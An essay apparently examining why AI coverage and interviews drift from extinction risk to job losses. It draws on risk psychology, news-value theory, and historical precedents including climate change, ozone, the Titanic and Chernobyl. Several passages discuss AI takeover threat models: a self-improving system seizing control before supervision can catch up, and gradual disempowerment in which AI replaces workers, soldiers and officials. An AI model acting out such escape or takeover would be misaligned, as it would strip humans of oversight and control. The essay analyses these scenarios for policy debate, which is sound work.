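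*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports a survey of 2,014 people in Ukraine in the autumn of 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were very or rather worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those on whom the war had had relatively little effect. This is the opposite of what the finite pool of worry implies, even though a war might be expected to crowd out other worries more than a pandemic does. Worry didn't rise steadily with the war's effect, however, since the figure for people in between was 40%. The survey was also conducted only once, and anxious people may give high answers to every question about danger.

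There is much stronger evidence that people's attention is limited than that their worry is limited. People can ask only one question at a time, so someone who asks about jobs may be just as worried about extinction as someone who asks about it.

Limited attention may still reduce concern eventually. *Fading attention to environmental issues may have a lasting impact* (AZoLifeSciences, 2020) describes research by the psychologists Kellen Mrkva and Leaf Van Boven, who found that people saw a danger as more threatening after directing their attention to it a few times for a few seconds. Mrkva worried that climate change was already losing ground, since only 2% of Americans called it the country's most important problem, down from 5% the previous December. But that question measures how readily an issue comes to mind without prompting. People had to choose one problem, and many who chose the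 pandemic could have been as worried about the climate as before.

Job losses and extinction are also both possible effects of AI, whereas the pandemic and climate change have separate causes. Sisco and colleagues found that when COVID-19 received more attention on Twitter, climate change and terrorism received less but unemployment received more, presumably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. Attention to AI could similarly increase attention to both jobs and extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's experiments are better evidence of this than any study of the pandemic would be, because they tested warnings about AI directly.

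Worry could also lead to a question about careers through what Weber calls the single action bias. People worried about a danger often take one precaution and then stop, because the first action makes them feel better. Farmers concerned about global warming might change how they grew crops, change how they sold them or lobby the government, but they rarely did more than one of these. A father who asks Geoffrey Hinton what his son should study has done something about AI, and may feel less need to do anything else. This comparison is speculative. The farmers may also have been more sensible than Weber suggests, since a farmer who can store grain for a bad year may have less need for crop insurance.

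### Why superintelligence ought to be frightening

The psychologist Paul Slovic's research suggests that people would be more alarmed by AI than by familiar dangers. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. The ratings formed two main groups. "Dread" covers dangers that people can't control and that could be catastrophic, such as nuclear war. "Unknown risk" covers dangers that are new, poorly understood or hard to detect, such as early genetic engineering. Hazards that score highly on dread frighten people more than their death tolls alone would justify.

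Superintelligence would seem to score very highly on both. Keynes concludes that AI has all the "fright factors" on a list from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, which include being uncontrollable, catastrophic, new, poorly understood and slow to show its harms. James Hammitt made much the same argument about unfamiliar risks.

Slovic's work conflicts with the theory of psychological distance over delayed harms. In Slovic's work, a delay before the harm appears helps make a risk seem unknown and therefore more frightening, but under the theory of psychological distance, it should make the danger feel more distant and therefore less frightening. Researchers have not settled the matter. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people perceived coronavirus and climate change, reports that participants' ratings of how immediate the consequences were did not combine reliably with their ratings of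 how well science, or they themselves, understood the risk.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared how 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts judged short descriptions of what AI might do, including creating many jobs and coming to regard humans as a threat. The experts consistently expected less risk and more benefit than the public did. This fits Slovic's theory, in which familiarity makes a hazard less frightening. People who work with nuclear power also fear it less than the public does. But the paper also cites an American survey in which most people were more concerned about job losses than about existential risk.

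Whether AI causes dread may depend on what people picture when they hear the word. Weber argued that people who imagine climate change as a gradual rise in temperature see it as familiar and manageable, because they could always move north. Only sudden, catastrophic change of the kind shown in disaster films should cause dread. Similarly, someone who pictures AI as a chatbot that helps with emails sees it as familiar, useful and easy to close. Brauner and colleagues note that people generally consider a technology safer when they find it useful.

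*Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (Wiggins, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary form of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy but have a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next 50 years. Wiggins, who writes about the psychology of investing, thinks most people would reject it. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI is higher and covers only the next decade, but it has provoked nothing like the same reaction. Nuclear power makes people think of bombs and meltdowns, while Wiggins thinks many people still see AI as a helpful tool.

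He also finds the term "P(doom)", researchers' shorthand for the probability of catastrophe, wonderfully bland. Weber cites research showing that reports of "mad cow disease" frighten people more than reports that use the disease's scientific name.

These theories are compatible with one another, but they fit different observations:

| Observation | Fits well | Hard to explain by |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy's audiences hear that they have two years left and ask about jobs | Attribute substitution, availability | Dread, distance in time |
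| Blumenthal quotes a warning about human existence, then suggests it was about jobs | Attribute substitution | Avoidance of thoughts of death, since he raised the subject |
| The public sees more risk in AI than experts do | Dread and unknown risk | The idea that AI feels harmless |
| People paid less attention to the climate during the pandemic but mostly stayed concerned | Limited attention | Limited worry |
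| The Indian Express tells AI to "get in line" behind other dooms | Limited attention | Dread |

Slovic's theory better explains what people say when a researcher asks them to rate a danger, while attribute substitution and availability better explain what they bring up themselves. People asked directly about superintelligence may well think of the frightening version, but when they choose the subject, they talk about the AI they know.

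### What makes something news

Interviewers and editors have the same psychology as everyone else, but they also have deadlines, audiences and specialisms. In 1965 Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge studied how four Norwegian newspapers had covered crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. They proposed that events are more likely to become news when they are sudden, clear, unexpected, negative and relevant to readers, and when they involve powerful countries or individual people. Events are also more likely to be reported if they fit into the time between one edition and the next. Newspapers report the opening of a dam, for example, but not the years spent building it.

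An argument that superintelligence may kill everyone has the same problem as the half-built dam, because it gives reporters no new event to cover. Coxon's resignation was an event, and so were the open letter and the extinction statement of 2023, which were created by people who wanted coverage. These events explain why extinction made headlines when it did, which counts somewhat against the theory that journalists can't face the subject. A company's layoff announcement is also an event, and reporters can interview workers about losing their jobs.

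Galtung and Ruge's factors don't all favour jobs. One of them is negativity, and extinction is worse news than unemployment. The lack of an event also doesn't explain why an interviewer who already has Hinton in the studio would ask him about careers. The audience is a better explanation, since interviewers are supposed to ask what their viewers want to know, and most viewers have a job or a child who will need one.

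Journalists' specialisms may also matter. In *Making News* (1978), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman described how news organisations station reporters where they expect news, such as courts and government offices. Governments publish employment figures every month, and an economics correspondent knows what they mean and whom to call about them. No office publishes a monthly figure for the risk of extinction, and few newsrooms have a correspondent who could challenge one. A journalist can judge Yampolskiy's answer to a question about drivers, but may have to take his word on whether anybody could control a superintelligence. Critics of the coverage in September 2026 complained that interviewers did take his word for it.

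News organisations also have limited space. Spisak and colleagues cite Jian-Hua Zhu's argument that one news topic gains prominence only if others lose it. Their Facebook figures fit this, because sharing of climate links recovered in the autumn of 2020, when wildfires and drought gave people new events to share. The recovery was largest in the western United States, where the fires were. But Spisak and colleagues can't tell whether people lost interest in climate stories or news outlets published fewer of them.

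### Why attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. They learn what a solution would require of them, their interest declines, and the problem then gets little attention, though interest may briefly return. Downs thought problems were most likely to go through this cycle when they harm only a minority, result from arrangements that benefit many people, and are not exciting enough to hold attention.

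AI's recent history looks a little like Downs's issue-attention cycle. Extinction became front-page news in 2023 and again after Coxon resigned, yet in May 2026 the BBC's *Question Time* discussed AI without anyone warning of it. Slowing AI down would also deprive people of tools they use and investments they own. But Downs's conditions for an issue to go through the cycle apply at least as well to jobs. AI has put only a minority of people out of work so far, and the companies that use it benefit. So the cycle can explain why people stop talking about extinction, but not why they talk about jobs instead.

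The literary scholar Rob Nixon's idea of "slow violence" poses a bigger difficulty. He used the phrase in a 2011 book for harm that happens gradually and out of sight, such as poisoning from chemicals left behind after a war. It produces no spectacular images, so news organisations neglect it, and its victims, who are often poor, get little help. Climate change is an example, as Peter Kalmus's complaint about the news cycle suggests.

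In the usual AI catastrophe scenario, the end comes quickly, but many nearer-term harms are slower and harder to see, such as hiring software that quietly rejects certain applicants, or the stress that builds up in workers who filter disturbing content. If Nixon is right, we would expect journalists to neglect these too, and Timnit Gebru's group has complained since 2023 that they do. A preference for visible events can explain why reporters ask about layoffs, but not why they would favor nearer-term harms in general. Bias and exploitation may get less attention than job losses for much the same reasons as extinction does.

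### What researchers have counted in AI coverage

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) analysed thirty years of AI coverage in the New York Times, using paid online workers to label paragraphs for optimism, pessimism and particular hopes and fears. They found that coverage rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worries about ethics, AI's effect on work and losing control of AI all grew in the later years. If talk of one danger had been crowding out talk of another, one of these worries should have shrunk, at least as a share of coverage.

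Brauner and colleagues summarise later studies that found more negative coverage. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) scored newspaper headlines from before and after the launch of ChatGPT on an index of AI anxiety. Coverage increased and became more negative, and articles often presented AI as something to fear, beyond human control. A 2024 analysis of the technology magazine WIRED found that both positive and negative language became more intense. Another study, however, found that news coverage tended to emphasise benefits and play down risks. The results differ partly because researchers chose different publications and years, and because stories about job losses and extinction can both count as negative.

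These studies measured the tone and content of articles, not the questions that interviewers ask. Steven Bartlett asked Yampolskiy more questions about superintelligence than about jobs, but that count covers a single podcast, whose host had two hours and did not have to produce a story for a news desk. Interviewers on an evening news programme might ask a different mix of questions.

Comparing interviews with different guests would be more informative. If routine is the cause, interviewers should also turn to practical and familiar matters with guests whose subjects aren't frightening. For example, they might ask an engineer about electricity bills when she has come to explain nuclear fusion. If interviewers change the subject this way far more often when the guest predicts that everyone will die, the prediction itself is probably putting them off.

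## The case that near and distant harms are one problem

If jobs and extinction are connected problems, someone who answers a warning of extinction with a question about jobs hasn't changed the subject. Several researchers think they are closely connected, and some were arguing this years before ChatGPT. Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophes, quoted Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and suggested that they stop arguing over which kind of AI deserved attention. Baum thought both sides could persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, and could support research and laws that would help now and later.

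*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) calls the apparent gap between the two sides a mistake. Today's policies and research directions could shape what happens when AI is much more powerful, so anyone worried about that future has a reason to care about present problems. People who work on present problems could in turn use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. These arguments show that the two subjects affect each other, but not that they are one problem.

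### What "near-term" means

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using "near-term" and "long-term" for four different distinctions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the AI exists now or would have to be much more advanced.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects are immediate or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem well or are speculating.
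- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be "near" on one and "far" on another. Jacob Coxon's warning is speculative and extreme and concerns much more advanced AI, but he expects the disaster within a few years. Biased hiring software is already in use, yet it could affect inequality for generations. Senator Blumenthal's question about jobs was also speculative and concerned a large change that would probably require better AI than GPT-4. In those respects it was closer to Sam Altman's warning than to a complaint about hiring software.

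Prunkl and Whittlestone think the simple division leads people to argue past each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had presented superhuman AI as a threat to humanity, and in 2016 Oren Etzioni argued against him using a survey in which experts said they didn't expect it soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone could usefully work on the danger yet. Someone who asks Coxon about jobs may have the same doubt, and Coxon could easily mistake it for indifference.

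Clearer terms won't remove every disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that someone who believes in helping the worst-off first will probably work on fairness and social justice, whatever they think about extreme or uncertain risks.

### Agreeing on what to do but not why

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who face an urgent practical problem but can't settle a deep disagreement agree on what to do without having to agree on why. Legal scholars credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

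Stix and Maas suggested four subjects on which the two sides could do this:

- how researchers should handle work that others could misuse
- military AI
- protecting public debate from disinformation
- protecting people from systems that secretly influence what they believe

On the last of these, one side might worry about companies that exploit personal data, and the other about a future government using the technology to make its values permanent. Both could support the same restrictions.

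David Sirota and Liron Shapira reached an agreement of this kind when they both supported a pause in building data centres without needing to share a reason. Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle, and this one is an example. If companies could build clean data centres that lowered people's bills, Shapira would still want to stop them, but many of his allies might not.

These agreements can also be so vague that two groups agree companies should develop AI "responsibly" and then find that they want different laws. Stix and Maas also call the agreements stopgaps, because people who set a disagreement aside may never have the conversation that would have led both to a better policy.

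They support their case for unity with examples from other fields. A public quarrel in 2003 may have weakened nanotechnology researchers' influence, while scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about a 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. These examples make the advice plausible, but they are too few to show how much unity contributed.

### Disaster by accumulation

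Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries "are different" from Timnit Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses his remark as an example of separating nearer harms from existential risk. She rejects that separation, arguing that harms like those Gebru describes could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

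In the usual scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an abrupt event, typically caused by a superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She calls existential risk accumulative when it builds up through many smaller harms. Each harm makes society less able to recover from the next, until some event sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

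Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made it hard to know what is true, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No superintelligence is involved, and any one of these problems might have been manageable alone.

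One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but the world largely recovered, so it doesn't give much reason to think the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate how likely her scenario is, and wants researchers to test the idea with computer simulations.

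### From job loss to loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people would lose much of their influence if AI replaced their labour, without anyone having planned it. This catastrophe would not require a superintelligence to seize power or a sudden collapse, and the economy might even be booming. The paper's reasoning is that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both need human labour to function. About 60% of US GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%.

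Kulveit and colleagues also discuss culture, but the route from jobs through government is easier to follow. It depends on an assumption at every link:

| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 1. AI does nearly all work better or more cheaply than people | Displaced workers have no other kind of work to move into |
| 2. People lose their wages and the power to strike | Neither redistribution nor owning shares makes up for the loss |
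| 3. Governments live on taxes from AI and neglect their citizens | Governments listen to people largely because they need their work and taxes |
| 4. AI replaces soldiers, police and officials | The AI carries out orders that people might have refused |
| 5. Voters and protesters fail to reverse the change | Those who gain from AI can outmanoeuvre the opposition |
| 6. Humanity loses control for good | No realistic way of regaining influence remains |

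The first link could be hard to notice as it happens. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI spreads, then collapse before machines can do everything. An executive questioned by a senator while wages were rising could truthfully say that workers were doing well.

People may also stop learning skills that they expect machines to acquire, which would speed up the replacement. So when Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton what his son should study, he was asking about part of this process, even if he didn't intend to.

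The usual remedy for lost wages is a basic income, paid by the government to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people comfortable, but warn that it would also give the state economic power over them. A basic income might therefore solve the problem of unemployment but leave people with less control over their government.

The best evidence for the third link comes from countries that rely on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens. Those two countries are better examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say.

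Norway also has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, because they pay little tax on wages and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that voting works only while the people who run the country and its security forces respect the result. That makes the fourth link especially important, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

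Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the fifth link. He says that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only the processes that make the danger worse, and imagines a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. People have fought over new technologies in the past, and he expects them to fight over AI, perhaps violently enough to cause a crisis before AI itself does. The opposition to American data centres in 2026 fits his view. His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. But their answer, that companies could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, shows only that the opposition might lose.

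The last link turns a bad situation into an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that this requires people to lose their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so depending on AI or losing control temporarily is not enough.

Some versions of the chain are much shorter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) goes almost directly from AI displacing workers to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. The shorter chain is easier to follow, but it makes the outcome look more certain than it is, because a government could pay displaced workers.

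If each of the six links in the full chain had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be about 26%. These figures are only illustrative, and there may be other ways to reach the same outcome.

If this account is right, Blumenthal may have been asking about the beginning of a catastrophe when he asked about jobs. Roman Yampolskiy may also have still been talking about catastrophe when he brought up 99% unemployment. But a reporter who asks only which jobs will disappear will learn about only the first step. To understand how job losses could lead to catastrophe, she would have to ask why a government would keep listening to people whose work it no longer needed.

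### Whether the worries compete

Zvi Mowshowitz, who complained in 2023 that senators weren't mentioning extinction, thinks that worrying about one harm from AI usually makes people worry more about the others, not less. He argues that learning about a new danger from AI rarely makes anyone think its other dangers are smaller, and that measures against one kind of harm mostly help with the other or have no effect on it. He therefore expects the distraction argument to be false in most cases.

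He allows for exceptions, since budgets and political attention are limited. Some quick fixes for current models wouldn't work on more powerful ones, and an opponent who hears five arguments may answer only the weakest.

Mowshowitz sees a more serious conflict between different existential risks. People who fear that a few leaders will use AI to seize power want to spread control of it widely, while those who fear that AI itself will escape control may want to keep it in very few hands. Kasirzadeh's advice faces a version of this conflict. She recommends centralised control for decisive risks, similar to the system that limits nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that watch different parts of society. She thinks governments can combine the two. But an authority strong enough to stop anyone from building a superintelligence would also be a target for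 people who want to seize power, and Kulveit and colleagues' fourth link concerns governments that citizens can no longer resist.

### Where the policies meet and part

Some measures would help with both nearer-term harms and existential risk, while others would help much more with one than the other.

| Measure | Nearer-term harms | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Can find bias and privacy failures | Can find dangerous abilities | Could track how much authority people hand over to AI |
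| Incident reporting | Reveals repeated harm | Reveals near misses | Could reveal trends across industries |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Encourages caution, up to a point | Weak, since no single company is to blame |
| Limits on training compute | Little effect on models already in use | Could delay the most powerful models | Could buy time |
| A ban on superintelligence | Little effect | Addresses the danger directly | Partial, since less capable AI could still replace workers |
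| Rules against discrimination | Address the harm directly | Almost no effect | Small effect |

Even the shared measures require choices. Checking whether hiring software rejects too many women is a different job from testing whether a model can break into computers, and a law that simply required "audits" might lead to only one of them. Incident reports help both sides because small failures can reveal larger dangers, as the July attack on Hugging Face did. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Nobody could sue after extinction, and a company that would go bankrupt after one large disaster has little extra financial reason to prevent a disaster a thousand times worse.

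Taxing AI is harder to classify. *Position* recommends that governments introduce such a tax before they lose interest in their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to support human workers. But a government that depends on taxes from AI is also the third link in the chain Kulveit and colleagues describe. The tax would protect people only if they kept enough power to decide how the government spent the revenue.

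Kulveit and colleagues describe limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. A country that insists on human workers and human decisions may fall behind those that don't, so the limits would need international cooperation. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### Objections from both sides

People who fear a sudden takeover can argue that it doesn't depend on any of these links. If a system improved itself faster than anyone could supervise it, as Coxon fears, it might take control while most people still had jobs, and a good unemployment policy would make no difference. One of Mowshowitz's readers argues that halting AI development would also reduce many nearer-term harms, but fixing those harms one at a time would not prevent a takeover. Stix and Maas partly answer this by arguing that nearer-term problems can leave a society more vulnerable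 to advanced AI. A government that can't agree on basic facts would probably struggle to stop a dangerous project. But it would be an exaggeration to say that a question about jobs is a question about a sudden takeover.

People who work on present harms have a different complaint. If wrongful arrests matter because they weaken trust in institutions, and lost trust matters because it could contribute to a collapse, then the people arrested become a means to somebody else's goal. Kasirzadeh herself says that not every social harm has existential implications, and her scenario concentrates on those that could disrupt whole systems. A harm that ruins a few hundred lives without threatening any system could easily be overlooked.

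This objection doesn't refute the causal claim, since a wrongful arrest can be bad in itself and also weaken an institution. But it is a good reason not to require that a harm be linked to extinction before it gets attention. Stix and Maas's approach avoids the problem, because people who care about the victims can keep that as their reason, but it gives up the claim that everyone is working on one problem.

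## What earlier warnings of catastrophe show

Bill McKibben published one of the first popular books on climate change in 1989, and in 2023 he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He said that people had failed to heed early warnings about the climate, so "it would be smart to actually think this one through". *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You*, an article in the partisan American newsletter The Dossier, quotes him to argue the opposite, that the people who were wrong about the climate are now wrong about AI. The history doesn't clearly support either argument.

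### Climate change

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, used about a century of temperature records to show that the world was roughly 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980. He was 99% confident that such a large rise was not due to chance. He estimated that Washington, which used to have a hot summer in one year out of three, would have one in 55% to 70% of years by the 1990s. But he said that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect.

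Politicians responded to Hansen's warning itself rather than turning to other problems. According to Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress*, members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide within weeks of his testimony, and George H. W. Bush promised to mobilise other countries if he became president. The article also describes Hansen as 99% certain that pollution was causing droughts, a claim he had been careful not to make.

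Nearer concerns became decisive once action would cost money. In 1997 governments agreed in Kyoto on a treaty to limit greenhouse gases. In 2001 President George W. Bush opposed it because it would cause "serious harm to the U.S. economy", and he cited a 95–0 Senate vote. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that American officials across the political spectrum thought the treaty a bad deal. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would pay far more than it gained, and might lose even if every country complied. Sunstein doesn't vouch for those studies, and he believes a better treaty would benefit the world. If his account is right, the politicians weighed the danger against a nearer economic cost, rather than ignoring it, and chose to avoid the cost. That choice may have been a terrible mistake.

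Opponents of climate treaties said the treaties would destroy jobs, whereas a senator who asks an AI executive about jobs is worried that the technology itself will destroy them. Slowing AI down might save those jobs. The claim that a pause in AI would hand the lead to China is much closer to Bush's objection.

Another reply to climate warnings was that the money would do more good elsewhere. In 2004 the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg asked eight prominent economists which projects the world should start with if it had $50 billion to improve global welfare. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus Final Results* lists HIV/AIDS, hunger, free trade and malaria as their top priorities. For hunger, they recommended spending $12 billion on vitamins and minerals for people who lack them. The full ranking of 17 proposals, in the Minneapolis Fed's *Copenhagen Consensus priority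 proposals*, has three climate proposals in the last three places, including the Kyoto treaty. The panel rated all three "bad", meaning they would cost more than they were worth.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs wrote in *Seeking a global solution* that the headline conclusions did not hold up under close scrutiny. He also objected that the panel consisted only of economists. Lomborg answered in Times Higher Education's *$50 billion* that climatologists and malaria experts can't say which of their problems is the better investment, and that a bigger budget would only take the world further down the same list. Thomas Schelling, a member of the panel, later thought it was misleading to have put climate change at the bottom.

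Lomborg at least had the two problems compared openly, unlike someone who asks about jobs in passing. The weakness of his exercise is that it imagined a single budget for both. A carbon tax doesn't come out of the money for malaria, so rejecting the tax doesn't free up money for mosquito nets. Likewise, a government could ban the development of superintelligence without cutting its programmes for displaced workers, though its officials might have less time for those programmes.

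The public may also have heard a milder warning than the scientists privately believed. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) collected studies that compared forecasts by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, with what happened later. In 2001 the panel predicted that the sea would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank much faster than the panel's models had simulated. But the panel's first report predicted more warming than occurred, and its later claims about hurricanes were about as strong as those of other experts.

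Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a reassuring one. Critics reinforce the habit. In February 1992 NASA warned that a major ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and a Washington Times editorial accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said it would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 an ozone hole comparable to some Antarctic ones opened over the Arctic.

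Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that the studies cover only a small share of climate forecasts. Their finding also transfers poorly to AI. It fits Jacob Coxon's remark that senior researchers soften their language in public, but Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups that must reach a consensus, and the best-known warnings about AI come from individuals, on podcasts and in books. People who warn about superintelligence also have no past cases to study, whereas Hansen could point to a century of measurements.

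### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers replied that the science was unproven and that restrictions would be expensive. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals, in September 1987, and the US Senate approved it unanimously. Sunstein reported twenty years later that emissions had fallen by more than 95%.

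Ozone depletion, like climate change, was slow and invisible, yet governments acted on it. *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) attributes the difference to "bridging metaphors" from popular culture, which made the ozone hole easy to understand, and to a sense of immediate risk in everyday life, both of which climate change lacked. Most people can picture a shield with a hole in it, and they already knew what skin cancer was. The Association for Psychological Science adds that many people changed what they bought, and that those who denied the problem made no significant counterarguments. It warns against expecting the same response to other crises based on this one case.

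Sunstein thinks costs and benefits mattered most. The United States expected to avoid so much illness that the required cuts would have been worthwhile even if no other country had made them. American companies were also leading the development of substitutes. Others dispute his explanation. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann discussed it in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012). Daniel Magraw objected that Sunstein plays down significant differences between ozone and climate, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable.

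The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, so the 28 months between the hole and the treaty make the response look quicker than it was. Diplomats had already signed a framework agreement on protecting the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the British scientists published their discovery. The discovery made negotiations that were already under way more urgent.

### The Titanic and Chernobyl

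Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In the chapter "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", they consider why people dismiss such warnings, using the Titanic and Chernobyl as examples. They write that when authorities insist a disaster cannot happen, people "have difficulty believing in the disaster even after it has begun".

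The Titanic received several warnings of ice on 14 April 1912 and kept steaming at nearly full speed. Late that evening, the radio operator of a nearby ship, the Californian, called to say that his ship had stopped because it was surrounded by ice. The Titanic's operator, busy sending passengers' private telegrams, told him to shut up. This is one of the closest historical examples of someone neglecting a great danger for a small task. After the collision, the first lifeboats left partly empty because many passengers thought the lit deck was safer than a small boat on a freezing ocean.

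Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that lowering the control rods to shut down a reactor of Chernobyl's type could briefly increase its power, but nobody properly warned the plant's operators. After the explosion on 26 April 1986, the engineer in charge refused to believe that the reactor core was gone. Officials waited about 36 hours to begin evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat, partly because they feared causing panic.

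Both cases support what Yudkowsky and Soares say about disbelief. They are weaker evidence about public debate, because the people who failed to react were mostly those in charge, and the passengers and townspeople knew much less. Ships had hit ice before, and engineers understood what could go wrong in a reactor, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still in dispute. Survivors could also learn from both accidents. Two years after the Titanic sank, for example, governments agreed on a convention requiring lifeboat places for everyone on board.

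Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project that teaches behavioural ethics, reviewed the book and declined to judge whether superintelligence would end humanity, because well-qualified experts disagree. It largely endorsed the chapter on disbelief, which it considered within its expertise. The review agrees that researchers, executives and investors are pressing ahead recklessly because of money, the prospect of glory, excessive optimism and the difficulty of imagining something that doesn't exist yet. It adds the sunk-cost effect, people's reluctance to abandon a project they have already spent a lot on.

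That endorsement applies to the people who build AI, and we can infer little from it about a senator or television viewer who asks about jobs. It also cites the psychology as a reason builders might ignore a real danger. But the same psychology would operate if the danger were imaginary, so it can't help anyone decide whether the danger is real.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the blog of their AI company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book isn't filled with the evidence its title leads readers to expect. A more sympathetic reader makes a better point about the history in a footnote to *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*. He thinks humanity has risen to some tough and dangerous challenges, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and damage to the ozone layer, and can do so once the public sees a risk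 clearly. The arms treaties have only partly succeeded, since several countries still have nuclear weapons, but they resemble the problem of restraining a technology more closely than a shipwreck does.

### Famine and the year 2000

In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, David Shariatmadari (2025) answers Yudkowsky and Soares by citing earlier predictions of catastrophe that failed, from Thomas Malthus on overpopulation to the year-2000 computer problem. He adds that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

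The biologist Paul Ehrlich made the best-known modern forecast of this kind. In his bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines did occur in Bangladesh and elsewhere that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he had predicted. Farmers in Asia had begun to plant new high-yield wheat and rice, and food production grew faster than the population.

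Ehrlich's warning probably did little to bring about this outcome. Plant breeders had been working on the new wheat since the 1940s, and he had written that crash programmes would come too late. He also supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries that seemed beyond saving, with India as the leading example. Someone who responded to his warning of catastrophe by asking instead about people who were hungry that year would have been right.

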